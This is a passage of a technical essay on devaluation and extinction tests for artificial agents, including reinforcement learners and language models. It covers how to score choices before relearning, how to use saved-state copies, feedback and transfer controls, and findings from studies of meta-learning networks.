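Some evidence goes against this account. Harris, Kwok and Gottlieb, in *The Partial Reinforcement Extinction Effect Depends on Learning About Nonreinforced Trials*, attribute the slower extinction to what animals learn on unrewarded trials, not to the lower rate of reward making a change harder to detect. The effect also does not always occur. In *No effect of partial reinforcement on fear extinction learning and memory*, mice trained with a signal that preceded a shock on only half of its presentations lost their fear of it no more slowly than mice trained with consistent shocks. Doubling the training from 6 trials to 12 did not change this result.

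An animal can also keep responding after it has detected the change. Gallistel describes mice that received a pellet each time a lever had been extended for 10 seconds. When the pellets stopped, the mice soon stopped poking their noses into the food hopper, so they evidently knew that no food was coming, but they kept pressing the lever for much longer. Gallistel suggests that visiting the hopper is only a way to collect food, while pressing the lever also tests whether food has returned. If that's right, persistence in extinction may be a kind of exploration rather than a habit or a failure to notice the change.

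Extinction is probably easier for many artificial agents to detect than for rats. A rat in a devaluation experiment has usually earned food on only some of its presses, so a few unrewarded presses at the start of the test are familiar. *Reconceptualized Associative Learning* argues that when rewards come at random moments, a missing reward doesn't occur at any particular time and can't affect the animal as an event. In most simulations, a missing reward is an event, because the agent receives a reward of 0 at a definite step, immediately after its choice.

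### Extinction and renewal in a simulated maze

If extinction teaches an agent that its situation has changed, the old behaviour may return when the old situation does, which psychologists call renewal. *Context, Learning, and Extinction*, by Gershman, Blei and Niv, explains renewal by proposing that the animal infers which of several hidden causes is currently producing its observations.

Kappel and Cheng (2025), in *Global remapping emerges as the mechanism for renewal of context-dependent behavior*, reproduced renewal in a neural network that moved through a T-shaped maze using simulated camera images. The agent received a reward of 20 for reaching a spot in the left arm and a penalty of 1 for every other step. It trained for 200 trials under white light, then spent 200 under blue light with no reward. It kept going to the left arm at first, but its visits soon fell to the baseline rate.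 When the white light returned, still with no reward, the agent went back to the left arm and stopped only gradually. In an agent kept under white light throughout, the behavior extinguished and showed no renewal.

Renewal also depended on how the network trained. The standard agent stored all its past experience and trained on random samples of it, so it kept replaying the rewarded trials while it learned that the blue maze was empty. A version that could sample only its last five trials learned the original task but showed no renewal.

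This network had no memory and kept updating its weights, so freezing them would have prevented extinction. In a recurrent agent with frozen weights, extinction takes place in the hidden state, and clearing that state restores the trained behaviour completely. An experimenter can therefore repeat an extinction test on the same agent without the decline that LeBlanc and colleagues saw in their rats' second test. But if the agent resumes an extinguished action when its surroundings change, this isn't evidence that it values the outcome again, since the goal in Kappel and Cheng's maze was equally unrewarding under both lights.

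### Hiding outcomes from people

Experimenters can keep human participants from discovering that outcomes have stopped. In one experiment by de Wit and colleagues, participants learned to press a pedal to prevent a shock to the left or right wrist. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist, told participants that this wrist was safe, and ran nine trials without delivering any shocks. They did not tell participants that the other wrist was safe too. Responding fell by 74% on average for the disconnected wrist and by 2% for the other.

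The test was short, with only three trials for each wrist and three for a signal that had always been safe. The task also hid the fact that the shocks had stopped, because someone who pressed the pedal in time expected no shock and got none. Only a person who failed to press could discover the change. In a similar experiment with loud noises and 16 test trials, participants did not respond any less to prevent the noise they still expected. An experimenter could hide the change from an artificial agent in the same way, by training it to prevent a penalty.

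Food rewards don't offer this protection. When de Wit and colleagues tested people who had pressed keys for snacks, each unrewarded press produced a grey circle, as it had in training. Rewards had become available about every 10 seconds in training, and the test included a minute of pressing for the snack that participants still wanted, so they missed about six expected rewards. If the rewards had come at random, an agent with the 5% prior would by then be about 95% sure that they had stopped. Yet in one of the two studies, people pressed for that snack more than they had at the end of training. They may not have inferred that the rewards had stopped, or they may have inferred it and kept pressing anyway, like Gallistel's mice.

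For longer tests, de Wit and colleagues use "nominal extinction", in which participants see no results but know they are still earning points. In one version, two images from training appeared 27 times each, and participants had to respond only to the one associated with the snack they preferred. They pressed about 22 times for that snack and fewer than 3 times for the other, so hiding the results did not make them give up. Since the instructions specified which snack to work for, the test measured whether people could connect each image with its snack more than whether they would spontaneously act on the snack's value.

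Gillan, Otto and colleagues (2015), in *Model-based learning protects against forming habits*, controlled more carefully for the loss of feedback. Ninety people recruited online played two interleaved games, one for gold coins and one for silver. Each coin was worth 25 cents, and each choice cost 1 cent. After 200 trials, the experimenters announced that they would no longer show the results but that nothing else about the game had changed. Participants then made four choices without feedback before learning that their container for one type of coin was full, so further coins of that type were worthless. The four trials gave them time to adjust to the missing feedback, so the adjustment would not be confused with the effect of devaluation.

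The test consisted of 20 more trials, 10 for each type of coin. Participants could save a cent by not responding for the worthless coins. Many did so every time, while many others responded equally often for both types. Participants took an average of 5.4 valuable coins and 0.6 worthless ones when Gillan and colleagues let them collect coins by clicking, so the devaluation had worked. People whose earlier choices showed more model-based learning were more sensitive to devaluation, which supports the idea that the test measured what they had learned beforehand.

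Hiding results during a test can keep people from changing their choices merely because rewards have stopped. In a second experiment by Gillan and colleagues, 95 people chose between two options, one of which usually led to the coin that would later become worthless. In the last 50 training trials, reaching that coin gave a 90% chance of reward, compared with 10% for the other coin. The researchers set these odds to create a strong preference that devaluation would have to overcome. If they had shown an empty result after every test choice, people would have noticed the absence of the frequently rewarded coin much sooner than that of the other. They might have switched options for that reason alone, and with no undevalued group for comparison, the switch would have looked like sensitivity to devaluation. Gillan and colleagues therefore showed no results in the ten test trials.

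### Inputs the agent has never met

Zero rewards are a familiar input for most agents, since a network trained on bandits has observed many unrewarded trials, but a marker for missing rewards may be new. If the experimenter adds the marker as an extra input after training, its weights will be untrained and could bias the network towards either action. A matched control would show the same bias, so the experimenter would be unlikely to mistake it for a devaluation effect. But if the marker makes both the devalued and control agents choose B, it could hide a real devaluation effect.

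The agent can learn what the marker means if the marker sometimes appears during training. The hidden rewards must still count towards what the training algorithm maximises. Otherwise the agent will learn that its choices don't matter when the marker is present, and may choose at random throughout the test. The experimenter should also hide rewards regardless of their size and of the action that earned them. If the marker mostly replaced poor rewards, the agent could infer from it that the hidden reward was probably poor. Some training episodes also need long runs of hidden rewards, because 20 in a row could otherwise be as unfamiliar as a marker the agent had never seen.

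An experimenter can give a language model the instruction that Gillan and colleagues gave people, but the model may not act as if the instruction were true. It may also infer the results from other observations.

Before relying on any of these methods, the experimenter can try it on agents whose outcomes have kept their value. If hiding the result is neutral, an agent that chose A before should keep choosing A for as long as the test will last.

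## Test designs that measure choice before relearning

An agent may learn from a test even when the experimenter hides the outcomes, because it may notice that they are missing. Its first choice avoids this problem because no test choice has yet been rewarded or left unrewarded. A rat can make only one first choice after devaluation, but an experimenter can collect hundreds from copies of an artificial agent, and can undo anything the agent learns by restoring an earlier state.

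### Scoring the first choice

In the simplest design, the experimenter trains matched agents, devalues the outcome for half of them, starts the test and scores only the first action each one takes. The test can still deliver outcomes, because they arrive too late to affect that action. In the earlier example with three agents, the fast model-free learner and the goal-directed agent differed only on the first of 20 choices.

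If each agent makes only one choice and each group has 20 agents, the standard error of the difference in choice rates between the groups can reach 16 percentage points, so the experimenter could easily miss a moderate devaluation effect. Language models also tend to repeat their last recorded action, which makes the effect smaller.

The first choice at test comes too late to measure choice before relearning if the agent could already take the trained action during devaluation. Many choices take more than one step. For example, a simulated robot may start towards one exit, look around and turn back. The experimenter must decide in advance whether to score its first turn or the exit it reaches. Either measure works if the robot observes no outcome before the scored event.

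### Many copies of one agent

To measure the first choice more precisely, the experimenter saves the agent's state after devaluation and starts many copies from it. The experimenter discards each copy after one choice, so no copy can learn from its own result or another copy's.

If the agent chooses A with probability p, the standard error of the proportion measured in n copies is

√(p(1 − p) / n).

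The standard error of a choice proportion p is largest when p is 0.5, so testing 400 copies of an agent gives a standard error of at most 2.5 percentage points. The devaluation effect is the difference between the devalued agent's proportion and its control's, so its standard error is at most about 3.5 points when 400 copies of each are tested.

Wang and colleagues' network outputs a probability for each arm, so the experimenter can read these probabilities from the saved state without making copies. Copies are useful when a choice takes several steps, or when the developer of a language model does not reveal its probabilities.

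The saved state must include everything that could affect the choice. For a network with frozen weights, that means the hidden state or context and the state of the environment. If the weights keep changing, Schulz and Scheuber add that copies should also share the training procedure's running statistics and stored experience. But the copies must not share their random numbers. A program that also restores its random number generator will make the same choice 400 times, which gives the experimenter only one observation. A language model set to give its most likely answer has much the same problem, so the experimenter may have to vary the wording or the order of the options.

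Testing copies of one agent also doesn't show how another agent would have turned out. For instance, only some of the networks trained with Wang and colleagues' procedure mastered the Harlow task. A claim about a training method therefore requires testing agents trained independently from different random starting weights.

Suppose a method produces agents that choose A half the time on average, but the probability of choosing A varies between agents with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The table shows the standard error of this average for different ways of collecting 400 choices.

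| Independently trained agents | Copies of each | Standard error for the method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 20.1 points |
| 10 | 40 | 6.7 points |
| 100 | 4 | 3.0 points |
| 400 | 1 | 2.5 points |

An experimenter who treated 400 copies of one agent as 400 separate agents would report the last figure when the first was correct. Training usually takes much more compute than testing, so a sensible compromise is to train as many agents as the available compute allows and test enough copies of each to make the remaining sampling error small.

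### Returning to the saved state

The experimenter can also test one agent repeatedly, restoring its saved state after every trial. This is equivalent to testing separate copies one after another, and suits robots and other systems that are hard to run in parallel.

The agent must return to the state saved after devaluation. Wang and colleagues reset their network's hidden activity at the start of each new episode. This makes sense between unrelated tasks, but a reset after devaluation within an episode would erase the new value.

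The next table uses the running example, in which A's outcome has fallen in value from 1.0 to 0 and B's outcome is worth 0.6. The test is rewarded. The weights store the original preference for A and, in the goal-directed agent, which outcome A produces. Only the hidden state contains the new value.

| Agent | Choices of A in 20 trials, no reset | Reset to the saved state | Reset to a blank state |
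|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free, α = 0.01 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Model-free, α = 0.5 | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| Goal-directed | 0 | 0 | 20 |

A control whose outcome kept its value chooses A 20 times throughout. The fast learner looks goal-directed without a reset, and the goal-directed agent looks habitual after a blank reset. Only a reset to the saved state classifies all three correctly.

Resetting the agent to a blank state is safe if it needs nothing from the episode. For a language model, restoring the saved state means restoring the conversation up to the end of devaluation, along with any notes file the model can edit. The experimenter should also check for changes outside the agent, such as a door that stays open after the first trial. If the restoration works, the proportion of A choices should not drift across trials.

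### Comparing tests with and without feedback

None of these designs shows how much an agent would have relearned in an ordinary rewarded test. To find out, the experimenter can prepare devalued and undevalued copies and test some of each with feedback and some without. The devaluation effect without feedback reflects what the agents knew before the test. The increase in the effect when they receive feedback measures relearning:

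relearning = effect with feedback − effect without feedback.

The next table applies this to tests of 20 trials. The last agent is goal-directed but missed the devaluation phase, so it still expects A's outcome to be worth 1.0. It moves its estimate of that value halfway towards each reward it observes.

| Agent | Effect without feedback | Effect with feedback | Relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free, α = 0.01 | 0 points | 0 points | 0 points |
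| Model-free, α = 0.5 | 0 points | 95 points | 95 points |
| Goal-directed | 100 points | 100 points | 0 points |
| Goal-directed, unaware of the new value | 0 points | 95 points | 95 points |

The second and fourth agents have identical scores. The comparison shows that feedback changed their choices, but it doesn't show whether they updated the value of an action or of an outcome. Checking that the agent knows the new value before the test would identify the fourth agent, and a transfer test, which the next section covers, can help distinguish the other agents.

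The third agent's effect is already 100 points without feedback, so relearning cannot increase it. Its score of 0 therefore does not mean that the agent is incapable of relearning. The experimenter could measure this ability separately in a copy of the agent for which the outcome kept its value.

The first choice comes before any feedback, so the devaluation effect on the first trial should be the same whether or not the test gives feedback. If it differs, something other than feedback has distorted the comparison. For example, telling the agent that results will be hidden could change its first choice.

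### One learner under both kinds of test

*The LoCA Regret* (van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) describes a method called Local Change Adaptation, which comes close to this comparison. A learner first trains in an environment with two exits, which give rewards of 4 and 2. The experimenter then cuts the first exit's reward to 1 and trains the learner only in a small area around that exit. The learner cannot leave this area without ending the episode, so it discovers the lower reward without practising the longer routes that lead there. Finally, it trains everywhere with the new rewards. At intervals, the experimenter pauses training and measures how often the learner, starting between the exits, reaches the one that is now better.

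The score, called regret, adds up the learner's failures over this final phase:

regret = Σ (1 − fᵢ) × Δ,

where fᵢ is the fraction of runs that reach the better exit at the i-th evaluation and Δ is the number of training steps between evaluations. A learner that chooses correctly from the first evaluation onwards has a regret of 0. The table gives results from a small grid, averaged over 10 training runs, in thousands of steps. "From scratch" means that the learner trained on the new rewards without the first two phases.

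| Learner | Regret from scratch | Regret after devaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | 7.3 | 0.0 |
| Planner with irrelevant information added | 33.0 | 0.0 |
| Model-free, Sarsa(λ) | 30.1 | 14.9 |
| Model-free, Q-learning | 68.3 | 39.5 |

From scratch, the planner with irrelevant information learned about as slowly as Sarsa(λ), so learning speed did not show which could plan, but the first evaluation after devaluation did. A regret above 0 is harder to interpret, because a weaker planner that learned the same kind of model but updated only the value of its current position had a regret of 1.7.

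Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, tested learners both while they trained only near the devalued exit and after they could train everywhere. The researchers froze learning during each test, including the weights, internal models and stored experience. Three simple model-based learners performed similarly on the original task. Only one switched exits during the local training, but all three mastered the new task once they could train everywhere. Testing only in the later phase would have made all three look adaptable. Wan and colleagues note that most reinforcement learning algorithms, with or without a model, can adapt when they experience the whole changed environment.

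The two learners that failed both had models. One updated only the value of its current position, so the values of distant positions did not reflect the new information. The other predicted two steps ahead but assumed it would keep acting as it had before. A learner can therefore have a model of the world and still fail a devaluation test if it does not use the model in the right way.

During the local training, Sarsa(λ) earned more in evaluations than these two model-based learners because it still walked to the devalued exit and collected a reward of 1, while they mostly wandered back and forth and earned nothing. Rewards can therefore be misleading too, and an experimenter should score what the agent chooses, since an agent can earn more by persisting with a devalued action than by wandering.

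Wan and colleagues also tested PlaNet and DreamerV2, two larger model-based systems that learn from camera images, in a simulated arm-reaching task. Neither adapted during the local training. DreamerV2 overestimated the value of the devalued target when it kept its old experience. When the researchers cleared that experience, it learned the target's new value but forgot the rewards elsewhere. Clearing an agent's stored experience before devaluation, as the earlier section on devaluation recommended, can therefore make the agent forget the value of the alternative, and the experimenter should check for this.

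These experiments had no matched learners whose outcome kept its value. They also relied on freezing the learning algorithm, which would not stop a meta-learner from learning in its hidden state. The experimenter would have to restore that agent's hidden state after each evaluation run. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) uses a simpler version that omits the final phase and gives the agent no explicit signal that the task has changed. This version can test adaptation, but it provides no relearning curve for comparison.

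At the other extreme, an experimenter may measure choice only after long retraining. In one simulation, *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022) trained an agent on a choice between pressing a lever and leisure, then stopped rewarding the lever, made leisure more rewarding, and measured the agent's choices after 750 trials under the new rules. This is a reasonable way to study whether long training makes behaviour harder to change, but it would be a poor way to find out what the agent knew when the rules changed, since even the slow learner in the running example switches after 51 tries.

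### False and shuffled outcomes

An experimenter can measure the influence of feedback more directly by falsifying it. The experimenter shows the rewards that a devalued copy would receive to a copy whose outcome has kept its value. If that copy stops choosing A as quickly as a devalued copy does, feedback alone is enough to produce the switch. The reverse test, which shows a devalued copy the rewards that A produced before devaluation, is also informative.

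In this table, B always pays 0.6, and the goal-directed agent again updates its expectations by half after each outcome.

| Agent | Choices of A in 20 trials, value kept but A appears to pay 0 | Devalued but A appears to pay 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Model-free, α = 0.01 | 20 | 20 |
| Model-free, α = 0.5 | 1 | 20 |
| Goal-directed | 1 | 0 |

The fast model-free learner follows the displayed rewards regardless of devaluation. The goal-directed agent also responds to false bad news, so giving up A in the first condition isn't evidence that an agent lacks goal-directed control. In the second condition, the goal-directed agent avoids A from the start, so it sees the false good news only if it tries A by accident. If it did so on 5% of trials, it would take about 40 trials on average to see the two false rewards needed to make A look better than B. This test should therefore be short as well.

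Shuffling the rewards helps test whether an agent moves away from A because of the reward A gives or because reward has fallen in general. The experimenter records the rewards that one copy of the agent earns and gives them to a second copy in random order, whatever it chooses. The second copy receives the same total, but its rewards no longer indicate which action is better. If both copies move away from A at the same rate, they may be reacting to the general fall in reward.

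Schulz and Scheuber used a similar control to study learned helplessness. In each of 16 pairs, two identical copies of a small language model took the same actions and got equally many rewards, but only one copy's rewards depended on its actions. That copy later learned a new task faster in every pair. The difference persisted in the weights, so the experiment does not show how shuffled rewards would affect a frozen model. It suggests that experimenters should discard any agent trained on shuffled rewards.

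False outcomes can also fail because they are implausible. If an agent's observation shows that it received a worthless blue token, a message reporting a reward of 1 contradicts that observation. A language model may then discount the message or respond as if the test were a different task. The experimenter can check for this by including false outcomes that should not affect choice, such as a small change in the reward for an action the agent already prefers.

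### Han and colleagues' T-maze

In *Synergizing habits and goals with variational Bayes*, Han, Doya and colleagues (2024) scored a simulated agent's first two trials after devaluation. The agent used camera images to move through a T-shaped maze, where the left exit gave a reward of 1,000 and the right exit gave 500. A trial ended when the agent reached an exit or had taken 60 steps.

The agent had two tendencies. The habitual one depended on what the agent had seen so far. The goal-directed one came from a search for behaviour that the agent predicted would lead to a given goal image. The agent averaged the two, giving more weight to whichever was less uncertain.

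Han and colleagues independently trained 50 agents, each with a different random seed, for each training length of 40,000, 80,000, 160,000 and 320,000 steps. They then cut the left exit's reward to 0 and changed the agent's goal from an image of the left exit to an image of the right exit. Agents with the two shorter training periods switched significantly towards the right exit in their first two trials. After the longer periods, the change was less obvious and the habitual tendency had more weight.

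This resembles the overtraining effect that Adams reported in rats, but the comparison is limited because a programmed rule replaced the agent's goal. The rule chose the goal from remembered images of the best-rewarded place, which was now the right exit, so the agent did not have to work out that the left exit was no longer worth visiting. The experiment shows whether an agent can pursue a new goal against an old habit. In the running example, this is closer to telling the agent to get B's outcome than to telling it that A's outcome is worthless.

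On the first trial, agents that turned right had not yet found the left exit empty, so they could not have been responding to that result. Some agents approached the left exit and then turned round, also before receiving any reward. But the agents' weights were still updated every five steps during the test. The researchers had also changed the left exit's reward to 0 in the agent's memory. If this change applied to the experiences used for training, each update could have taught the agent to avoid the left exit before it went back there. The effect was probably small, because a trial allowed at most 12 updates, compared with 8,000 in the shortest training period.

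By the second trial, an agent that had gone left had experienced the missing reward. This was one of more than 2,300 stored experiences, and each update used a random sample of 60, so each had less than a 3% chance of including it. The recurrent network received images but not rewards, so its hidden state could not have reflected the missing reward either. Relearning therefore probably had little effect on the second trial. Scoring the two trials separately would have made this argument unnecessary.

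Pooling trials from the same agent also complicates the statistics. Han and colleagues analysed 100 trials for each training length, but these came from 50 agents, and two trials from one agent are unlikely to be independent. Using only each agent's first trial would give each proportion a standard error of up to 7.1 percentage points, compared with up to 5.0 for 100 independent trials.

Results from the later trials differed from those of the first two. Agents with longer training took longer to adapt to the new rewards, even though their habitual tendency became more uncertain and had less weight during this period than in agents with shorter training. Han and colleagues attribute part of the delay to the goal-directed system, which also had to adjust. Someone who measured only the speed of relearning could have attributed the whole delay to habit.

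A cleaner version would need few changes. Han and colleagues froze the agent in a separate experiment on unfamiliar goals, and freezing it here would have prevented all learning from reward. They could then have run 400 copies of each of the 50 agents for one trial, alongside copies whose goal and rewards had stayed the same. To test devaluation in the stricter sense, they could have placed the agent at the left exit so that it learned the exit's new value, and let it find its own goal.

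### A proposal for language models

*Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) proposes an experiment that separates feedback from testing within one conversation. A language model would move through a text maze of good and bad tiles, each marked by an emoji with no obvious meaning. After each move, instead of telling the model how it had done, the experimenter would shift its internal activity along a fixed pattern that earlier research had linked to how well a model is doing at its task. The shift would go in one direction for good tiles and in the opposite direction for bad ones.

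The model would then continue without these signals. If it still sought the good tiles more than a model that had never received the signals, it would have learned something that outlasted the feedback. The experimenter would then reverse the signals and test the model again without them. Williams also suggests adding random patterns of the same strength as a control, because any disturbance might change the model's behaviour.

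Williams's proposal is meant to test whether these internal signals act as rewards, so it is not a devaluation test. In the reversal phase, the model can keep moving onto the tiles, so a model-free learner could update the value of each move before the final test. The model can also see neighbouring tiles, so it could avoid an emoji whose value had fallen without representing where any action leads.

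An experimenter could adapt the maze by hiding each tile until the model steps on it. The model would first learn which route leads to which emoji. The experimenter would then devalue one emoji by presenting it outside the maze with the bad signal, return the model to the start and record its first choice of route. The experimenter could record this first choice many times by restoring the conversation to the end of the devaluation phase before each test. A matched copy of the model would receive the bad signal with a different emoji.

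### What to report

A reader can judge whether a test measured choice before relearning if the report gives the following details:

- How the agent learned the new value, and whether it could take the trained action at the time.
- Everything the agent observed between devaluation and each scored choice, including signs of the outcome other than reward.
- Which parts of the agent could change during the test, such as its weights, hidden state, context, stored experience and notes.
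- The exact state that the experimenter restored between trials, and evidence that the restoration worked.
- The definition of a choice, with results for the first one given separately.
- The number of independently trained agents and the number of copies of each, with standard errors calculated across agents for any claim about a training method.
- Results for matched agents whose outcome kept its value, in every condition.
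- Separate evidence that the agent knew the outcome's new value before the test.
- For any test with feedback, choices on each trial and the effect of false or shuffled outcomes.

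## Whether fast relearning can count as goal-directed

The case against using rewarded tests on fast learners rests on four premises:

1. An action is goal-directed only if the agent chooses it because it expects a certain outcome and currently values that outcome.
2. An agent that learns within an episode may stop a devalued action because of outcomes it observes during the test.
3. It can do this by lowering the value of the action, without knowing which outcome the action produces.
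4. The number of times the agent chose the action does not reveal whether this happened.

If all four are true, a devaluation effect in a rewarded test is poor evidence that the agent had been acting for the sake of the outcome.

If fast relearning counts as goal-directed merely because it ends in the right choice, slow relearning must count too. The slow learner in the running example also gives up action A, after 51 tries, even though it has no record of what A produces. A critic could reject the definition on the grounds that an agent that drops an action as soon as it stops being rewarded is serving a goal, namely reward. By that standard, every agent that learns from reward would be goal-directed.

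Whether a particular agent relearns during a test is an empirical matter, which an experimenter can settle by comparing tests with and without feedback.

The premise about lowering an action's value is more contentious, because a meta-learner's own learning procedure may be model-based even if the algorithm that trained its weights was not.

### A network that chose like a planner

Wang and colleagues gave their recurrent network a version of the two-step task, which Daw and colleagues designed in 2011 to distinguish planning from model-free learning in people. The task amounts to pressing one of two buttons to enter one of two rooms. The left button leads to room X 75% of the time and to room Y otherwise, and the right button does the reverse. One room gives a reward of 1 on 90% of visits and the other on 10%. The better room is chosen at random for each episode, but the buttons' probabilities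 stay the same.

The informative trials are those in which a button leads to its less usual room. Suppose the agent presses left, ends up in Y and gets a reward. A simple model-free learner raises the value of pressing left, because the reward followed that press. A planner raises the value of Y and then presses right, which is more likely to lead there.

Researchers therefore calculate the stay probability, which is how often the agent repeats its last button press, separately for each kind of trial. After a left press, the two learners should tend to do the following:

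| Result of pressing left | Simple model-free learner | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Room X, reward | Repeat | Repeat |
| Room X, no reward | Switch | Switch |
| Room Y, reward | Repeat | Switch |
| Room Y, no reward | Switch | Repeat |

Wang and colleagues' network showed the planner's pattern with its weights frozen, although a model-free algorithm had trained it. *Episodic Control as Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Ritter, Wang and colleagues, 2018) reports the same pattern in a network with an added long-term memory, on a version of the task where the better room could change during an episode. The paper concludes that a model-free algorithm can train a network to learn in a model-based way.

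If that is right, a meta-learner that abandons a devalued action after one bad result may have updated the value of the outcome and inferred the action's new value from it. The relearning itself would then be goal-directed, rather than model-free learning that only resembles foresight.

### The same choices without planning

*Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) showed that an agent can produce the planner's pattern without predicting where either button leads. Its simplest example, the reward-as-cue agent, treats the last trial's result as a signal. There are four signals, since the agent was in X or Y and was or wasn't rewarded. For each signal, the agent stores how often each button has led to reward on the next trial. Over many trials it learns to press right after a reward in Y, much as a rat learns to press a lever when a tone sounds.

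A second agent, which Akam and colleagues call latent-state, uses more than the last result. It assumes that one room is currently better and uses Bayes' rule to track which one. With the reward rates in Wang and colleagues' task, a single reward in Y raises the probability that Y is the better room from 50% to 90%. The agent then follows a fixed rule of pressing right if Y is probably better and left if X is.

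Ordinary model-free learning could supply that rule. When Y is the better room, pressing right is rewarded on 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70% of trials, and pressing left on 30%. An agent that stores these two averages for the situation "Y is better" will press right, even if it has no record that the right button usually leads to Y. A planner that uses a model of the buttons and rooms computes the same two averages.

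In Akam and colleagues' simulations of a simplified two-step task, the planner earned a reward on 64.9% of trials and a simple model-free learner on 59.4%. The latent-state agent did about as well as the planner, and the usual analyses of the two agents' choices gave much the same results. Akam and colleagues could tell these two agents apart by fitting a model of each to the choices, but they had 10 sessions of 10,000 trials from each agent. They expect this to be harder with the smaller, messier datasets from real subjects.

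They also found a flaw in the standard analysis. On their simplified task, even the simple model-free learner showed part of the planner's pattern. This happened because the learner tended to start a trial with a stronger preference when it was about to choose correctly, and correct choices lead more often to certain combinations of room and reward. Adding a term for the tendency to repeat correct choices removed the effect. Wang and colleagues used the standard analysis on a task with a larger difference between the rooms, so the same flaw may have exaggerated their result. The flaw probably doesn't explain the whole result, since a simple model-free learner would also repeat rewarded choices more often overall.

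Akam and colleagues think that people in the usual experiments are unlikely to use these shortcuts, because they do only about 200 trials and the experimenter explains the task first. A meta-learner gets far more practice. Ritter and colleagues trained theirs on 10,000 episodes of 100 trials, and the buttons worked the same way throughout, so it had plenty of opportunity to learn a fixed rule. Wang and colleagues suspected that their own network used such a rule.

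The latent-state agent also poses a problem for feedback-free tests. Suppose the experimenter puts it in room Y without letting it press a button, and it finds no reward there. It infers that X is probably the better room and presses left on its first choice. It thus passes the strictest version of the devaluation test by using a stored rule. A rat in an ordinary devaluation experiment is less likely to have such a rule, because sucrose did not gain and lose value during its training.

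This agent's choice depends on the current value of a room, but the agent doesn't predict which room its choice will lead to. It therefore isn't goal-directed by the definition used for rats, which requires the animal to choose an action because it expects a particular outcome. Akam and colleagues don't call the agent model-based, because they reserve that term for agents that make such predictions. But they also describe its estimate of the hidden situation as a kind of world model, and suggest that model-based and model-free learning differ by degree.

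### What later studies found inside such networks

Several researchers have looked at the networks' internal activity because choices alone don't settle the question. Ji-An and Mattar (2022), in *What do meta-reinforcement learning networks learn in two-stage decision-making?*, trained recurrent networks on the two-step task and fitted several kinds of model to their choice probabilities. Planning and latent-state models fitted best overall, but only the latent-state model matched the probabilities from trial to trial. The networks' activity also moved closer to the latent-state pattern with more training. This is the most direct evidence on the task Wang and colleagues used, and it supports Akam and colleagues' explanation, although it comes from a conference poster abstract.

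Alver and Precup (2021), in *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, argue that a meta-learner's hidden state holds a belief about which task it is facing. In one experiment, one of two arms always paid and the other never did. A meta-learner with ten pulls earned 9.5 on average. They then trained a second agent, erasing its memory after every pull but, from the second pull onwards, telling it which arm paid. It also earned 9.5, so they concluded that the first agent's memory had been carrying the same information. The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because 9.5 is the best possible average for any agent that has to guess once.

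Alver and Precup think their account explains why Wang and colleagues' network looked model-based, since an agent needs a model of how the task works to update its belief correctly. That is true in general, but the two-step task requires only a very simple model. The chance of reward depends only on the room, and the network's input identifies the room. The network can therefore work out which room is better without having learned where the buttons lead, which is the knowledge a devaluation test is supposed to detect.

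Other networks seem to plan. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent trained with a model-free algorithm to play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. They found plans in the agent's internal activity, and altering them changed its behaviour. This is strong evidence that model-free training can produce planning. But the agent was planning moves on a board, so the experiment does not show how an agent learns from a changed reward.

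Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, found a method that fits neither category. They trained a small transformer to read a record of exploration in an unfamiliar maze and name the best next move. While reading the record, the transformer marked the remembered steps that lay on the path to the reward, and it looked up these marks when it had to move. Like a DYNA agent, it used knowledge of where actions lead before the moment of choice. In branching mazes, its activity reflected the value of a position only within two or three steps of the reward, too short a range to guide it through the maze. It also did not trace the route when choosing, since its choices stayed correct when Fang and Rajan stopped it from consulting the middle of the route. However, they trained it on correct answers, so an agent that learns from reward might develop a different method.

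Within-episode learning can evidently take several forms, so a meta-learner's may not be model-free. The argument against rewarded tests still holds, because it requires only that an agent can relearn without knowing what its action produces. The one-unit network that halves a stored value after each failure shows that this is possible. The experimenter therefore can't tell from relearning during the test whether the agent knew what its action produced.

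### A transfer test

An experimenter who has to give feedback can still look for that knowledge by checking whether feedback on one action changes the agent's choice between others. Suppose actions A and C both produce a blue token worth 1.0, and action B produces a red token worth 0.6. The experimenter makes blue tokens worthless and has the agent take A once, so that it sees the result. The experimenter then removes A and offers a choice between C and B.

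A model-free learner with α = 0.5 lowers its value for A to 0.5 but still values C at 1.0, so it picks C. A goal-directed agent that learns at the same rate lowers its value for blue tokens to 0.5. Since C also produces blue tokens, C is now worth less than B, and the agent picks B without trying C again.

The closest published experiment is Doll and colleagues' variant of the two-step task, which *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (Kool, Cushman and Gershman, 2016) describes and simulates. Each trial begins in one of two starting states, and the choices in both lead with certainty to the same two later states. A planner that finds a reward after starting in one state should use that information when it next starts in the other, but a model-free learner should not, because it stores separate values for each starting state. People's choices look like a mixture of the two.

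However, the 1,000 model-free learners that Kool and colleagues simulated also showed some transfer. If one of the later states has given high rewards for a long time, a model-free learner will have learned to go there from both starting states, so its choices from the two match even though it learned each one separately. The effect was small, but it is a good reason to give the agent only one or two devalued outcomes and to score its first choice afterwards.

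Transfer can also happen because the agent has learned that two actions tend to have high chances of reward at the same time. Wang and colleagues trained networks on pairs of arms whose chances of reward always added up to 1, so a failure on one arm was evidence that the other was better. The networks learned to use this relationship, although the arms produced nothing but reward. When the relationship no longer held, they did worse than networks trained on unrelated arms. A network trained on tasks where A and C always had high chances of reward together might likewise avoid C after a bad result from A, regardless of what either action produced.

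A control condition can detect this. In a second group of copies, A produces a green token worth 0, and blue tokens keep their value. The reward from A is the same in both groups, so only an agent that distinguishes the tokens should behave differently between the groups.

| Agent | Choice after A gives a worthless blue token | Choice after A gives a worthless green token |
|---|---|---|
| Model-free, separate values for A and C | C | C |
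| Model-free, has learned that A and C pay alike | B | B |
| Goal-directed | B | C |

The last row assumes the agent doesn't suspect that C has also changed. If the agent did, it might pick B in both groups.

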